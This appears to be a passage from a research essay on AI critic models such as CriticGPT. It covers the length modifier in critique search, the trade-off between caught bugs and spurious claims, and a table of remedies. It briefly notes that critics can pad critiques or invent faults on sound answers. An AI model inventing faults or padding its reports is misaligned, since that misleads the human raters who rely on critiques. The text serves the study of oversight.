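A developer can set the modifier so that the search picks a critique raters are less likely to prefer. If the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry scale, a 0.7-point lead means a rater should prefer the two-passage critique to the six-passage one about 67% of the time. With a modifier of 0.3, the search picks the six-passage critique anyway. A developer might want this if missing a bug is much worse than reading a few bad comments.

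The modifier is in effect a bonus for each additional comment, like the hidden length bonus a reward model can learn from raters. But the developer knows the modifier's size and can change it without retraining the critic. The critic also never trains on it, so it doesn't learn to pad. Any length bias already in the reward model still remains in the total. To remove that bias, the developer would still need one of the corrections for reward models.

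### More real bugs, but more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues tested four settings of the modifier on code with natural bugs. Higher settings made critiques more comprehensive but also produced more spurious claims (nitpicks and hallucinated problems). A developer can choose whichever tested setting gives the preferred balance between the two.

The search worked less well with ChatGPT. It made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting brought their precision close to CriticGPT's best. A search can only choose among the critiques a model writes, so if nearly all of them include a false claim, the chosen one usually will too.

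The search's modifier counts highlighted passages, not words or claims, so a critic can still write a long comment or put three complaints in one comment. The modifier is also the same for every answer, although an answer with five bugs needs a longer critique than an answer with one.

Sound answers are a bigger problem. Because the program forces a highlight at the start, every one of the 28 candidates comments on at least one passage. If the answer has no faults, the critic has to invent one, raise a nitpick, or use the comment to say that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's main comparisons don't show how often this happens because they used answers with known bugs. When the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called "flawless", they used the version without the search. A developer could reduce the risk by first checking whether the answer has any flaw, as Saunders and colleagues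 did.

At a similar level of comprehensiveness, contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer spurious claims than the models did at any setting of the modifier. This is probably because contractors could edit individual comments. They could delete a nitpick and keep the serious bug listed after it, whereas the search can't remove the nitpick because it builds a critique only by adding to what is already there.

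The contractors were therefore checking the critic's claims one by one. This works better in some settings than in others. The labelers who used model critiques in 2022 could also reject any claim, yet the share of valid critiques stayed about the same as when they worked alone. The contractors could run the code, whereas the 2022 labelers had instructions to read only as much of the text as they needed.

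McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve would help raters most. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect a separate set of ratings at each point, train a model on each set and compare the models, which they consider too expensive. The answer probably also depends on who reads the critiques. Suppose a higher modifier adds two comments to each critique, each comment takes five minutes to check, and a serious bug wastes two hours if nobody catches it. The extra ten minutes of checking are then worthwhile only if the added comments reveal such a bug in more than one of every twelve critiques. That may be easy to justify in a security review, but a rater with fifteen minutes for each answer can't spend ten of them on two doubtful comments.

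### Which remedies discourage true findings

A good remedy should treat a real fault that nobody expected differently from an invented one. The table shows what happens when a critic adds either to its critique:

| Remedy | What it needs | Adding a real fault that no reference lists | Adding an invented fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-flaw labels from Saunders and colleagues | a rater who can check the claim | gets a yes if the rater can confirm it | gets a no if the rater notices |
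| MetaCritique | a reference answer and a reference critique | precision rises or stays at its maximum, and recall stays the same | precision falls |
| Claim matching by Li and colleagues | a person's critique | F1 falls | F1 falls equally |
| Rubric reward by Li and colleagues | a rubric and a model to apply it | no effect | no effect |
| Meta-verifier by Shao and colleagues | analyses rated by experts | no penalty if the checker agrees | a lower reward if the checker notices |
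| Search by McAleese and colleagues | a reward model and a chosen modifier | gains the modifier, plus or minus the change in reward | the same |

The entries for MetaCritique assume that it splits and judges the claims correctly, which GPT-4 did not always do. References are safest for measuring recall. Using them to measure precision as well, as in claim matching, penalizes a critic for every true finding that the reference lacks. A checker that looks at the answer itself doesn't have this problem, but it can reject true findings that are too subtle for it. Those may be the most valuable findings, since easy faults are more likely to have been found already.

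A developer could combine the approaches by measuring recall with known bugs, using a checker to test every claim and remove the false ones, and only then setting the length. The checker would do part of what the contractors did when they deleted comments. With fewer false claims left, a higher modifier would add fewer of them to the critique. None of these papers tests the full combination on a general critic, and the gain would depend on whether the checker can catch false claims that the critic missed.

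Nitpicks would be harder to remove, because a checker that looks only for false claims will approve them. The meta-verifier has some protection because the verifier must tie its complaints to a score, and the rubric in EnGRICH leaves out minor points. A critic for code or ordinary chat would need a similar scale for how much each fault matters. People would have to supply examples for that scale, and they may disagree about significance as often as the scientists who rated reviews of *Nature* papers did.
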